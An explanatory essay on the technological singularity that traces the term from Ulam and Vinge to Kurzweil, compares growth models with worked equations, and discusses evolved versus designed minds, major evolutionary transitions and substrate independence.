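# The technological singularity and the idea that intelligence moves from biology into matter

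## What people mean by "the singularity"

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change so fast that human affairs cannot continue as before. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. Many of them made it part of a longer story in which natural selection produced intelligence, people are now beginning to design it, and it may eventually leave biology and organise matter in general. People who tell this story usually add that the process is speeding up.

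For decades "the singularity" was mainly a futurists' term, but in 2026 the heads of some AI companies began applying it to the present. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and his rival Elon Musk both say the world is already in the singularity, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the phrase "the AI exponential". Six days after Altman's remark, the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) argued that we are not, because AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. Whether these views conflict depends on what each person means by the word, which has had more than one meaning almost from the start.

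### Von Neumann's remark and Vinge's essay

The earliest known use of the term is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam. His friend and fellow mathematician von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory and modern computing, had died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence is Ulam's summary of the conversation, though later writers often print it as von Neumann's own words. Ulam gave no date for the conversation and did not indicate which of them chose the phrase.

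In complex analysis, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, so it has no limit there, not even an infinite one. Ulam does not explain whether he or von Neumann had that sense in mind, and his sentence does not mention thinking machines.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The essay that made the term famous followed ten years later, at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. In that essay, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) claimed that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and that the change would be comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress,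 whereas he saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, people would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Researchers might build a computer that is awake and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. Interfaces between people and machines might become so close that the users could reasonably be called superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. The first three depend on better hardware, and Vinge used the steady improvement of hardware to estimate when any of the four might succeed. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. He gave years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been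 making such claims for thirty years.

Vinge argued from evolution that such a creation would make progress faster. Natural selection tests a design by building the animal and letting it live or die. People can test possibilities in their heads, and they solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection could. Machines that did this faster still would be roughly as far ahead of us as we are of other animals. They could also design better minds, a step that the statistician I. J. Good had already described in 1965 with his "ultraintelligent machine". The analogy gives a reason to expect a speed-up but no measure of its size. It also works best for problems that can be solved by thought alone, and much of science has to wait for experiments.

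Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. A mind like ours that ran a million times faster would have what he called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind, and he doubted that speed could produce it, since a thousand years of a dog's thinking might never add up to one human insight. If the singularity never came, he expected that hardware would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further. People would have some very powerful machines, but none would "wake up."

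The other widely used definition comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Six Epochs*, the Kurzweil Library's reproduction of the opening chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. It begins in the fifth of the six epochs into which he divides the history of the universe. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines. He says growth rates will "still be finite", but the growth curve will look vertical, and the change will seem like a break in history to people without enhancements.

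Vinge uses "the singularity" to mean an event caused by the creation of superhuman intelligence, while Kurzweil means a steep stretch of the curve of technological progress. The two versions need different evidence. Charts of past progress are directly relevant to Kurzweil's, since he expects the same curve to continue, but only partly relevant to Vinge's, since they cover a period without superhuman intelligence.

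### From nine meanings to three

*An overview of models of technological singularity*, by Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists nine meanings of the term found in the literature. Three concern pace: accelerating change in general, technology that helps people make better technology sooner, and progress that becomes infinite in a finite time (which Sandberg notes few if any people find plausible). Two concern minds: a feedback loop of self-improving intelligence, and simply the arrival of superintelligence. Another is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. The last three describe a break in how a society works: a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by too much complexity, and the inflexion point at which growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most people picture.

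Sandberg reduces these to three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had sorted the debate into the same three schools on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). Writers often conflate them because each makes the others more likely, but each can also be true without the others.

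One meaning of "the singularity" is accelerating change. If ordinary engineers kept doubling the speed of computers every two years for a century, change would accelerate without any machine designing its successor, and forecasters could predict the next decade's machines fairly well by extending the curve. The strong version of the accelerating-change school, as Yudkowsky describes it, holds that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves and is therefore predictable. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a horizon beyond which the future can't be predicted, though many people assert both.

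A horizon could arrive without any acceleration. In one of Sandberg's models, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low start. The machines eventually pass humans without improving themselves. The crossing might look sudden, because people notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it. Afterwards, people might find the machines' decisions very hard to foresee.

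An intelligence explosion might also stay inside one laboratory, with AI systems rapidly and repeatedly redesigning themselves while houses, laws and power stations changed at their usual speed. If the systems kept goals that their makers had chosen and published, outsiders could predict a fair amount of what the systems would do.

Not everyone accepts that the parts can be separated so easily. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argued that all careful accounts of a singularity expected by the middle of this century share three features: acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity, meaning a turning point that makes the old measures useless. But his own survey includes the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence but sees no discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the next step need not matter more than earlier ones did. One can reply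 that Chaisson is not describing a singularity, but then the dispute is about what the word means.

Some of the people arguing about the singularity in 2026 mean different things by it. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, explained the term for ABC News readers as the threshold at which technology can improve itself, which is the intelligence-explosion sense. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity* for *Fortune*, described a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. Someone could accept that this is happening and still deny that any AI improves itself. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, in *Import AI 477*, told economists at an International Monetary Fund meeting that the singularity was in its early stages, referring to AI that works at the frontier of human science, sometimes without human direction.

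The University of Sydney's denial concerns self-improvement, so it addresses Altman's claim, as Zahn reported it, but not Kahn's sense of the term. The university and Altman may disagree less than they seem to, because Axios also reported Anthropic's statement that Claude, its AI model, already helps to build more powerful AI. People are still involved in that process, and nobody has settled how much of it must run without them before the word "singularity" applies.

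### How much the horizon hides

Of the three meanings, the prediction horizon is the one its own author, Vinge, has retreated from the most. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open debate followed on a mailing list, as Hanson records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Several of the thirteen criticized Vinge's suggestion that the world after the singularity is unknowable.

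Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, thought some things about the world after a singularity were fairly predictable. A superintelligence would probably spread through space at a good fraction of the speed of light. If many independent agents competed, economic reasoning would still apply to them. And if people built the first superintelligence, it might well take on their values, so knowing those values would help predict the result. Michael Nielsen, who worked on quantum theory, pointed to physical and mathematical limits. Faster-than-light signals would allow messages into the past, so there is good reason to think that no mind will ever send such signals. Quantum mechanics rules out a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Computer scientists have proved that certain problems have no efficient solution on the kinds of computer now understood.

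Nielsen's examples are safer because they concern what our successors cannot do, whatever those successors want. Bostrom's depend on assumptions about motive, and the first would be false if a civilisation did not care to expand. But Bostrom also had an argument that does not depend on any particular forecast. If we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to prefer one way of bringing it about over another, because we could not foresee the effects of anything we do now. Very few writers on the subject, and certainly not Vinge, have believed that we are so ignorant.

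Hanson objected to the analogy behind the claim, in which Vinge compared humans facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing humans. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can and already have sciences of mind that apply to many possible minds, including minds more capable than ours. He expected the future to become gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, with no point beyond which prediction suddenly becomes impossible.

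In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continued for another few years, and its existence would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He was still drawn to the stronger claim but had no decisive argument for it. Over the previous five or ten years, he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person but supported by an enormous unconscious apparatus. From outside, such a mind would look like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

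In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and turned to what he now saw as the central issue, timing. Max More, another of the commentators, had also raised timing. He argued that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms, so he expected a surge rather than a singularity. This exchange leaves a weaker claim about the horizon, that forecasts about successors will be worse than forecasts about people, and worst on the details.

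### Four kinds of growth

Arguments about timing are arguments about growth, and a single equation covers most of the cases. Let X be the quantity that grows, for instance the stock of technical knowledge. Sandberg discusses the law

dX/dt = g·X^φ

The left side is the speed at which X is growing. The constant g sets the general pace, and the exponent φ (phi) expresses feedback, meaning how strongly existing X speeds up the making of more. Dividing both sides by X gives the proportional growth rate, g·X^(φ−1). As X grows, this rate falls if φ is below 1, stays constant if φ equals 1, and rises if φ is above 1.

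With φ below 1, X keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. At φ = 0 there is no feedback, so growth is linear. Sandberg notes that a civilisation spreading through space cannot outrun light, so the volume it can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which corresponds to φ = 2/3.

When φ equals 1, the percentage growth rate is constant. Growth is then exponential, so the quantity doubles at fixed intervals and never becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil illustrates this with lily pads that double in number every few days. They cover less than 1 percent of a lake when the owner leaves on holiday, and after seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, they cover all of it.

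With φ above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The percentage growth rate rises as X grows, which keeps shortening the doubling time, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

If g = 0.1 and X starts at 1, the solution for φ = 1 is X = e^(0.1t), where t is time, and X has reached only 2.72 at time 10. For φ = 2 the solution is X = 10/(10 − t), which reaches 2 at time 5 and 10 at time 9, and becomes infinite at time 10. The first doubling takes 5 units of time, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and so on. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into 10 units.

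The remaining curve needs a ceiling. An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. One version, with the same starting pace and a ceiling of 100, is

dX/dt = 0.1·X·(1 − X/100)

While X is small, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and has almost no effect on growth. As X nears 100, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows to a stop.

| Time | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 (exponential) | φ = 2 (hyperbolic) | S-curve, ceiling 100 |
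|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.67 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | none | 6.95 |
| 40 | 9 | 54.6 | none | 35.5 |
| 80 | 25 | 2,981 | none | 96.8 |

At time 10 the S-curve stands at 2.67 and the exponential at 2.72, a gap of less than 2 percent. Real measurements of technology or economic output are rarely accurate enough to detect such a gap, so someone with data up to time 10 could not tell which curve they were on. By time 80 the exponential is about thirty times the S-curve. A higher ceiling makes the early curves even harder to tell apart. With a ceiling of 1,000, the S-curve reaches 2.71 at time 10. A good fit to an exponential is therefore almost no evidence of whether a limit lies ahead, or where. Kurzweil's lily pads are an example of growth with a limit, since they stop spreading at the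 edge of the lake.

The same problem arises in distinguishing exponential from hyperbolic growth. If φ is 1.1 instead of 1, the formula reaches infinity at time 100, but at time 10 its value is only 2.87, compared with 2.72 for the exponential. A small error in estimating φ can therefore determine whether the model reaches infinity at all.

An exponential curve also has no special point that could supply a date. Kurzweil writes of the "knee of the curve", where the trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive, but the knee's position on a graph depends on the scale of the vertical axis. To get a year from exponential growth, one has to choose a separate threshold, such as the moment when a computer of a given price matches a human brain.

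Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, and some economists have rejected it for that reason. Sandberg describes an argument from growth theory that φ must equal 1. A value above 1 would make knowledge infinite at a finite time in the future, and a value below 1 would mean that knowledge was zero at a finite time in the past. The argument rules out both. Sandberg replies that nobody should expect a simple model to hold for all time. A hyperbola can describe growth accurately for centuries and then stop applying.

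Scientists generally don't take an infinity in a formula literally. Sandberg quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who say that such infinities do not occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Vinge had this in mind when he took the metaphor of a singularity from general relativity. He meant a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description has to take over. He did not claim that anything would become infinite, and he agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the term's greatest weakness.

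In the worked example, X passes 1,000 at time 9.99 and 10,000 at time 9.999, but at time 20 the formula gives minus 1. If X counts anything that takes material or time to make, some limit that the equation leaves out must apply before time 10. The hyperbola therefore gives a date by which its own assumptions will have broken down. Other evidence is needed to determine whether a slowdown, a collapse or a new kind of growth follows.

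## Evolved intellect and designed intellect

The growth equations work the same way whatever X stands for, but the longer story is specifically about intelligence. Writers often shorten it to a move "from biology to machines", which mixes up how a mind came about with what it is made of.

An *evolved intellect* is a mind whose basic structure comes from natural selection. Organisms varied, their offspring inherited some of the variation, and the variants that left more offspring became more common, without anyone intending the result. A *designed intellect* is a mind whose structure, or the process that produced it, was chosen by an intelligent agent for a purpose. Neither definition depends on the mind's substrate, the physical material in which it runs, so in principle either kind of mind could be biological or nonbiological.

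| | Biological substrate | Non-biological substrate |
|---|---|---|
| **Evolved** | A human | An emulated brain |
| **Designed** | An engineered brain | An AI system |

The right-hand column assumes that a non-biological system can have a mind, which some philosophers deny. Humans and AI systems already exist, while the other two examples are still mostly thought experiments.

An emulated brain is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Engineers would choose the scanner and the software, but they would copy the brain's structure rather than design it. The distinction between evolved and designed intellect therefore works only if "the process that produced it" means the process that gave the mind its organisation, not the one that moved that organisation into new material. An engineered brain is the reverse case, because its cells would be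 living neurons but someone would have decided how they connect and what the mind wants.

An intellect's origin may affect its motives, and its speed depends on the material it runs on. Vinge thought that millions of years of evolutionary baggage make humans regard competition as deadly, and that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign. If so, an emulated human would still have that baggage, though an engineered brain need not. Signals in mammalian brains travel at about a hundred metres per second, according to The Kurzweil Library's chapter, while signals in machines can approach the speed of light. An emulated human might therefore think at a machine's speed and still regard competition as deadly.

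### What counts as "designed"

An intellect can be partly designed, even by people who don't understand how it works. For thousands of years, dog breeders have chosen which animals mate, often for a purpose such as herding or guarding, and this has changed canine minds considerably. Breeders could do this without knowing anything about neurons. But they chose among variants that arose on their own, and the basic plan of a dog's brain is still a wolf's, so a dog is an evolved intellect with some designed traits.

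Whether a gene-edited child has a designed mind depends partly on the edit. An edit that only lowers the risk of heart disease designs nothing about the child's mind, but one that changed hundreds of genes active in the brain would be harder to classify. Even then, the editor would not be choosing the brain's structure directly. A genome encodes processes that cells carry out in response to each other and to their surroundings. It is not a blueprint, as Erden (2025) explains in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*. A developing brain grows more connections than it needs and then keeps the effective ones. An editor can change the inputs to this process but has to wait to see what kind of brain develops.

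In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) expect technology, such as genetic manipulation, eventually to shape structures of biological origin more than natural evolution does. That would be a sensible point to start calling these structures "designed" rather than "evolved", though nobody has a good way to measure which influence is greater.

A genetic algorithm runs selection inside a computer. A programmer generates many candidate solutions, scores them, discards the worst, then mutates and recombines the best, and repeats this for many rounds. Nobody chooses the winning solution directly, and possibly nobody understands it. But the programmer chose the scoring rule and the form candidates can take, so the solution counts as designed through the process that produced it. Nature has no separate scoring rule, because success in natural selection just means leaving more descendants.

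The programmer's choices also limit the result. Erden observes that genetic algorithms are good at finding the best values or combinations within a predefined structure, but do not create new structures on their own. He makes a partial exception for a small group of methods that imitate how embryos develop, though their results fall far short of living things.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which engineers train rather than write line by line. Engineers choose the network's layout, the training data and a measure of error. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, or weights, in small steps to reduce the error. Erden compares this to selection. The random starting weights supply a large pool of variation, and training strengthens the patterns that help and weakens the rest. The comparison is useful but loose, because gradient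 descent calculates which way to change each weight, whereas mutations occur regardless of whether they will help. Training also usually shapes one network rather than a breeding population.

A trained neural network presents the opposite problem to the dog. Engineers chose everything about how it came to exist, but they cannot explain what each part does just by looking inside. Erden contrasts this with nearly every other engineered system. A neural network therefore counts as a designed intellect only because the definition allows a chosen process. If the definition required a chosen structure, today's most capable AI systems would not qualify.

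In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, Google AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas describes pretrained models as compressed distillations of humanity's collective intelligence. A company that trains a model on a vast amount of human writing selects the texts without designing the habits of thought in them, so a designed mind could inherit some of the evolutionary baggage Vinge describes.

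The last hard case is an AI designed by another AI. The definition requires an intelligent agent, which need not be human, so a system that chooses its successor's layout and training for a purpose has produced a designed intellect. But if AI systems copied themselves with small variations, and the variants that spread best became common whether or not anyone wanted them, the systems would be evolving by natural selection. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) discusses AI lineages of this kind in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* and notes that the boundary between evolution and design would stay blurred. The descendants of such systems could belong in the same cell of the table as the emulated brain. Under these definitions, a move from evolved to designed minds might not be permanent.

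Even if evolution is itself intelligent, the minds it produces are not designed, because design requires a choice made for a purpose as well as intelligence. Natural selection can only retain variants that have already worked, so it cannot favour one because of what it will be good for later. Erden considers whether evolution is intelligent by using the free energy principle, a theory that living things preserve their internal order by improving their models of the world, seeking observations that fit those models, and looking for new information. He thinks this could serve as a basic definition of intelligence and might apply to evolution as a whole, though he leaves the question open.

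### Testing an idea before acting on it

Vinge also relies on this difference in foresight when he argues that minds outpace selection, and that machines could outpace both, by simulating an action instead of carrying it out. Besides adding speed, foresight lets a mind aim at a design whose half-finished stages would be useless, such as an arch that stands only once the last stone is in place. Selection struggles with such designs because each intermediate organism has to survive.

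Veitas and Weinbaum argue that natural evolution persistently selects the organisms with the best models of their surroundings, and that brains update those models faster than genes can change. On their account, thinking is part of evolution rather than an alternative to it, and the sequence from genes to brains to technology is one long trend towards better modelling.

Vinge's contrast also makes biology look slower than it is. Erden describes what biologists call exploratory processes, in which the body generates variants and selects among them within a single lifetime. When a white blood cell happens to match an invading virus or bacterium, it multiplies, its descendants mutate, and those that bind best multiply further. Evolution also reuses what it already has, so a small genetic change can produce much of an organ in a new place. In one experiment on fruit flies, changing where a single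 gene was active produced eye-like structures on the wings, with light-sensitive cells, although the flies could not see with them. Selection is therefore closer to thought than Vinge's contrast suggests, but they still differ because the immune system has to make each cell in order to test it.

A simulation's accuracy depends on its model. Veitas and Weinbaum warn that people's ability to model their surroundings is falling behind the pace of change, partly because people keep changing those surroundings. Acting on unreliable models can make the world even less predictable. Faster simulation would help only if the models also improved.

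The way engineers build AI systems today does not fully fit Vinge's account either. Training is closer to very fast trial and error than to working out a design in advance, and researchers often have to train a network to find out what it can do. Much of the advantage over natural selection comes from trials that take little time and effort, and foresight contributes less than the word "design" suggests.

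### From Butler's machines to Sutton's "age of design"

People described a transition from evolved to designed minds long before computers existed. Samuel Butler, later a novelist, applied Darwin's theory to machinery in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. It dates from June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* came out. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had arisen after plants and animals, and he traced the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, back to the lever. In his account, people design each machine but nobody designs the whole line of descent, because usefulness to people selects among machines as natural selection does among living things. Watches, for example, might one day replace clocks entirely and leave them as extinct as the dinosaurs.

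Butler concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He argued that people were steadily giving machines the power to regulate themselves, which would do for machines what intellect had done for humanity, and that humans would end up in the position horses and dogs are in now. He saw that the analogy was weakest on reproduction. Machines already helped to make other machines, but they depended entirely on people to continue their kind, and he thought their independence was very far off.

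The roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote *Mind Children* (1988), emphasized upbringing. In a later book, which The Kurzweil Library's chapter quotes, he called the robots of the 2040s our "evolutionary heirs", machines that would learn human skills and share human goals and values. Unlike Butler's machines, which descend from earlier machines, Moravec's descend from people, through teaching instead of genes. The claim about values is the least secure, because a machine could learn everything its teachers know how to do without coming to share their values.

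Ray Kurzweil expects a merger where Butler and Moravec expected heirs. What distinguishes his six epochs from one another is where information resides.

| Epoch | Where the information is | What leads to the next epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures | DNA evolves |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Brains evolve |
| 3. Brains | Neural patterns | Technology evolves |
| 4. Technology | Hardware and software designs | Technology masters biology's methods, including human intelligence |
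| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Technology that incorporates the methods of biology | Greatly expanded intelligence spreads outwards |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy at large | – |

In a video for Big Think, Kurzweil said that we are in an advanced stage of Epoch 4. He said that Epoch 5 would need machine intelligence equal to human intelligence and nanotechnology to put it inside human bodies and brains. The people of that epoch would not fit into any one cell of the two-by-two table, because their minds would be partly evolved and partly designed, and would run on a mixture of substrates.

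Kurzweil uses the term *indirection* for the way each epoch uses the information-processing methods of the previous one to create the next. Evolution guided by DNA produced animals with nervous systems, which could take in and store information during their lives. One species, humans, evolved the ability to form abstract models of the world and, with the help of thumbs, to build what they imagined. Their technology could eventually sense, store and evaluate information as well.

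Indirection best describes the middle of the table, where genes build brains and brains build computers. It fits the move from Epoch 1 to Epoch 2 less well, because atoms hold information in their structure but nothing in Epoch 1 processed that information as a genome or a brain does. Indirection also explains only the order of the epochs, not how long each one lasts, so the claim that the sequence is speeding up needs separate evidence.

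In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark classifies life by how much of itself it can redesign. He calls the body "hardware" and the skills and knowledge that control it "software". In Life 1.0, such as bacteria, evolution produces both. In Life 2.0, which includes humans, evolution produces the hardware, but individuals can acquire much of their own software, for instance by learning a language. Life 3.0 could redesign its hardware too. These categories do not match the division between evolved and designed intellects. An AI model that cannot choose its own chips or rewrite its own weights is a designed intellect but is not Life 3.0. A human who gained full control over the structure of their own brain might qualify, despite having started as an evolved intellect.

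Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on machine learning, distinguishes evolved minds from designed ones by whether their makers understand them. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he describes people, animals and plants as replicators, which can make copies of themselves without knowing how they work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child without understanding intelligence. Designers would understand the minds they make, and could therefore change them in new ways and at different speeds. Eventually, AIs might design other AIs, with no replication at all. Sutton calls this the "age of design" and counts it among four great stages in a history that runs from dust to stars, then to planets and life.

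Today's AI systems don't fit this account well. Patel raised the concern that people might be handing power to "entities we don't fully understand", and Erden makes a similar complaint about neural networks. Researchers understand the training method much better than the mind it produces, so they are partway between Sutton's designer and his parent. Replication is also unlikely to disappear, because anyone with a trained network's weights can copy them exactly, which no animal can do with its brain. Sutton may be right about where AI is heading, but his contrast describes a future science of intelligence better than it describes current practice.

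All these accounts place the important change in the last few centuries or in the future. Veitas and Weinbaum see a much slower process, "intelligence escaping the constraints of biology", which began about 2.5 million years ago when humans became toolmakers. They expect the distinction between natural and artificial to blur, but do not think biological structures have to disappear.

### Do designed minds belong among life's major transitions?

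Biologists have their own list of turning points. In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed eight "major evolutionary transitions", which Agüera y Arcas reproduces in the Antikythera chapter:

1. Self-copying molecules came together in compartments.
2. Separate genes joined up into chromosomes.
3. DNA and proteins took over work that RNA had done alone.
4. Simple cells gave rise to complex cells with a nucleus.
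5. Sexual populations arose from asexual clones.
6. Single-celled organisms gave rise to animals, plants and fungi.
7. Solitary animals formed colonies in which some members do not reproduce.
8. Primate societies became human societies with language.

In these transitions, entities that could once reproduce independently become able to do so only as parts of a larger whole, the parts divide the labour between them, and new ways of storing and transmitting information appear. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* stresses that a change in the basis of inheritance also alters what can evolve later. Chromosomes, for example, may have spread for a modest reason, such as keeping genes that work well together in the same offspring. But once organisms had chromosomes, they could develop networks of genes that separate replicators could not.

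In the 1970s, the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin described something similar, which he called a *metasystem transition*. In such a transition, several systems of the same kind come under a new level of control and then behave as a single system. Agüera y Arcas points out that Turchin stressed prediction. A combined system that models its surroundings better has a survival advantage.

Agüera y Arcas argues that AI belongs in this series. According to Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he defines intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future, and he traces the growth of human intelligence to people living and cooperating in societies. In his book he adds farming, cities and industry to the biologists' list. He compares the coal-fired engine to the mitochondrion, the part of a complex cell that supplies its energy, and the electrical grid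 to an early nervous system. Until the 2020s, he writes, machines made only simple, local predictions, much like reflexes, and people did all the higher-order thinking. He expects that complex predictors outside human heads will soon outnumber people. He regards this as a new partnership between humans and machines, and so as a continuation of the history of life.

AI meets two of the three criteria fairly well. People and AI systems already divide work between them, and a trained network is a new way to store and transmit what people know. The third criterion, reproduction, is harder to meet. To show how far people depend on machines, Agüera y Arcas imagines a weapon that destroys electronics across a continent. It would kill city dwellers in huge numbers but make no difference to the Pirahã, a people of the Amazon who can live off the forest with no tools at all. This shows that city dwellers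 need the system to live, and therefore to have children, but not that the system itself reproduces. A power grid, unlike an animal, has no offspring that inherit its traits.

The original list has the same problem. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports the criticism that the list's eighth item, human society, does not belong there because humans did not merge into a higher-level individual. Biologists have since concentrated on transitions that do produce one. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) note in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* that whether human society is or could become such an individual is still controversial. Anyone who uses this stricter criterion has to exclude language and cities before considering AI.

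Rainey applies the stricter criterion to AI. Developers retrain and update today's large language models, but the models do not reproduce in the Darwinian sense. They can change the conditions under which humans evolve without forming a new individual with them. To form such an individual, humans and AI would have to reproduce as a unit and pass on the unit's traits. This could happen if every child received an AI system derived from those of its parents. It could also happen through businesses. If a portable AI system stored a firm's routines and accumulated knowledge, people could copy it into a new setting, where it would recruit new staff and produce a firm resembling its parent. Competition would then favour the combinations of people and AI that were best at producing such descendants.

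Most transitions of this kind joined previously independent lineages, whereas humans made AI. Rainey doesn't think this rules out such a transition with AI, because new lineages sometimes arise inside an existing one. For example, some cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils began as cells of a single animal and now spread from host to host as independently evolving populations.

Erden's work suggests a different reason for doubt. He attributes evolution's bursts of complexity to the way it conserves core processes and recombines them into larger structures, and he links this in passing to the major transitions. He argues that neural networks do this badly because training one on something new tends to destroy what it had already learned. But Rainey observes that retraining carries improvements from one version of a system to the next, so a series of models can accumulate gains even if each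 network is poor at adding to its own knowledge.

AI therefore has a good claim to be a major transition in how information is stored and used, but so far it has not produced a new kind of evolutionary individual. If it did, older minds would not have to vanish. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* notes that simpler and more complex levels of life typically coexist after a transition. Bacteria still flourish alongside the complex cells that arose from them. Humans who became part of the new individual might fare differently. Rainey gives the example of the two microbes that joined to form the complex cell. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. He sees no guarantee in evolutionary theory that the partner that starts a transition ends up in control.

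## Can intelligence exist outside biology?

Whether machines end up as our partners, our heirs or part of us, the longer story needs intelligence that runs on something other than living cells. The thesis that this is possible is *substrate independence*: a mental capacity depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. The brain is a physical system, whose parts affect one another according to the laws of nature.
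2. The brain's mental capacities depend on how those parts are organised, meaning what each does in response to the others, and not on their material.
3. Another material can realise that organisation, or a different organisation that does the same work.
4. So another material can have those capacities.

The second half of premise 3 matters most for AI, because today's AI systems do not copy the organisation of a brain. A chess program, for example, can be organised in any way that wins games. The argument is less secure for experience, meaning whether it feels like anything to be the system. Two systems that do the same work in different ways might feel different things, or one might feel nothing. Capacity, meaning what a system can do, and experience therefore need separate arguments, and some of the best-known objections to machine minds concern only experience.

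### Emulating a brain

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made the argument more concrete in *The Singularity*. He argues that the human brain is a machine and that people will be able to emulate it within centuries. An emulation would be an AI because it would behave roughly as a person does. He concludes that people will build AI unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops them. Chalmers uses "intelligence" to refer only to behaviour, so his conclusion does not cover what the emulation feels.

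To support the first step, he points out that every other organ seems to be a system of law-governed parts. For the second, he argues that a computer can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and therefore anything made of them. This makes emulation possible in principle, but a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a brain might need more computing power than anyone will ever have. In practice, emulation depends on how much of that detail can be left out without changing behaviour.

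Some people reject the first premise because they think the mind is a separate, non-physical thing that acts on the brain, a view usually associated with Descartes. If they are right, some neurons fire without a sufficient physical cause. Neuroscientists have found no sign of this, though nobody has followed every neuron in a brain closely enough to rule it out. Chalmers is a milder kind of dualist who thinks facts about experience go beyond the physical facts. He still expects experience to accompany the right organisation in any material, and sees no reason for a dualist to restrict it to creatures with our biology.

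The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose accept that the brain obeys natural laws but deny that a computer could do everything the brain does. Lucas relied on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. He argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true and therefore is not such a system. Critics usually reply that the mathematician would first have to know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows this about a system as complicated as a human mind.

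Chalmers argues that intelligence could exist outside biology even if Lucas and Penrose are right. Penrose thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he still regards it as a mechanical system, so engineers could in principle build a device that used the same processes. It could not be the kind of chip that anyone makes today. Penrose's objection is therefore serious for current AI but much weaker against substrate independence.

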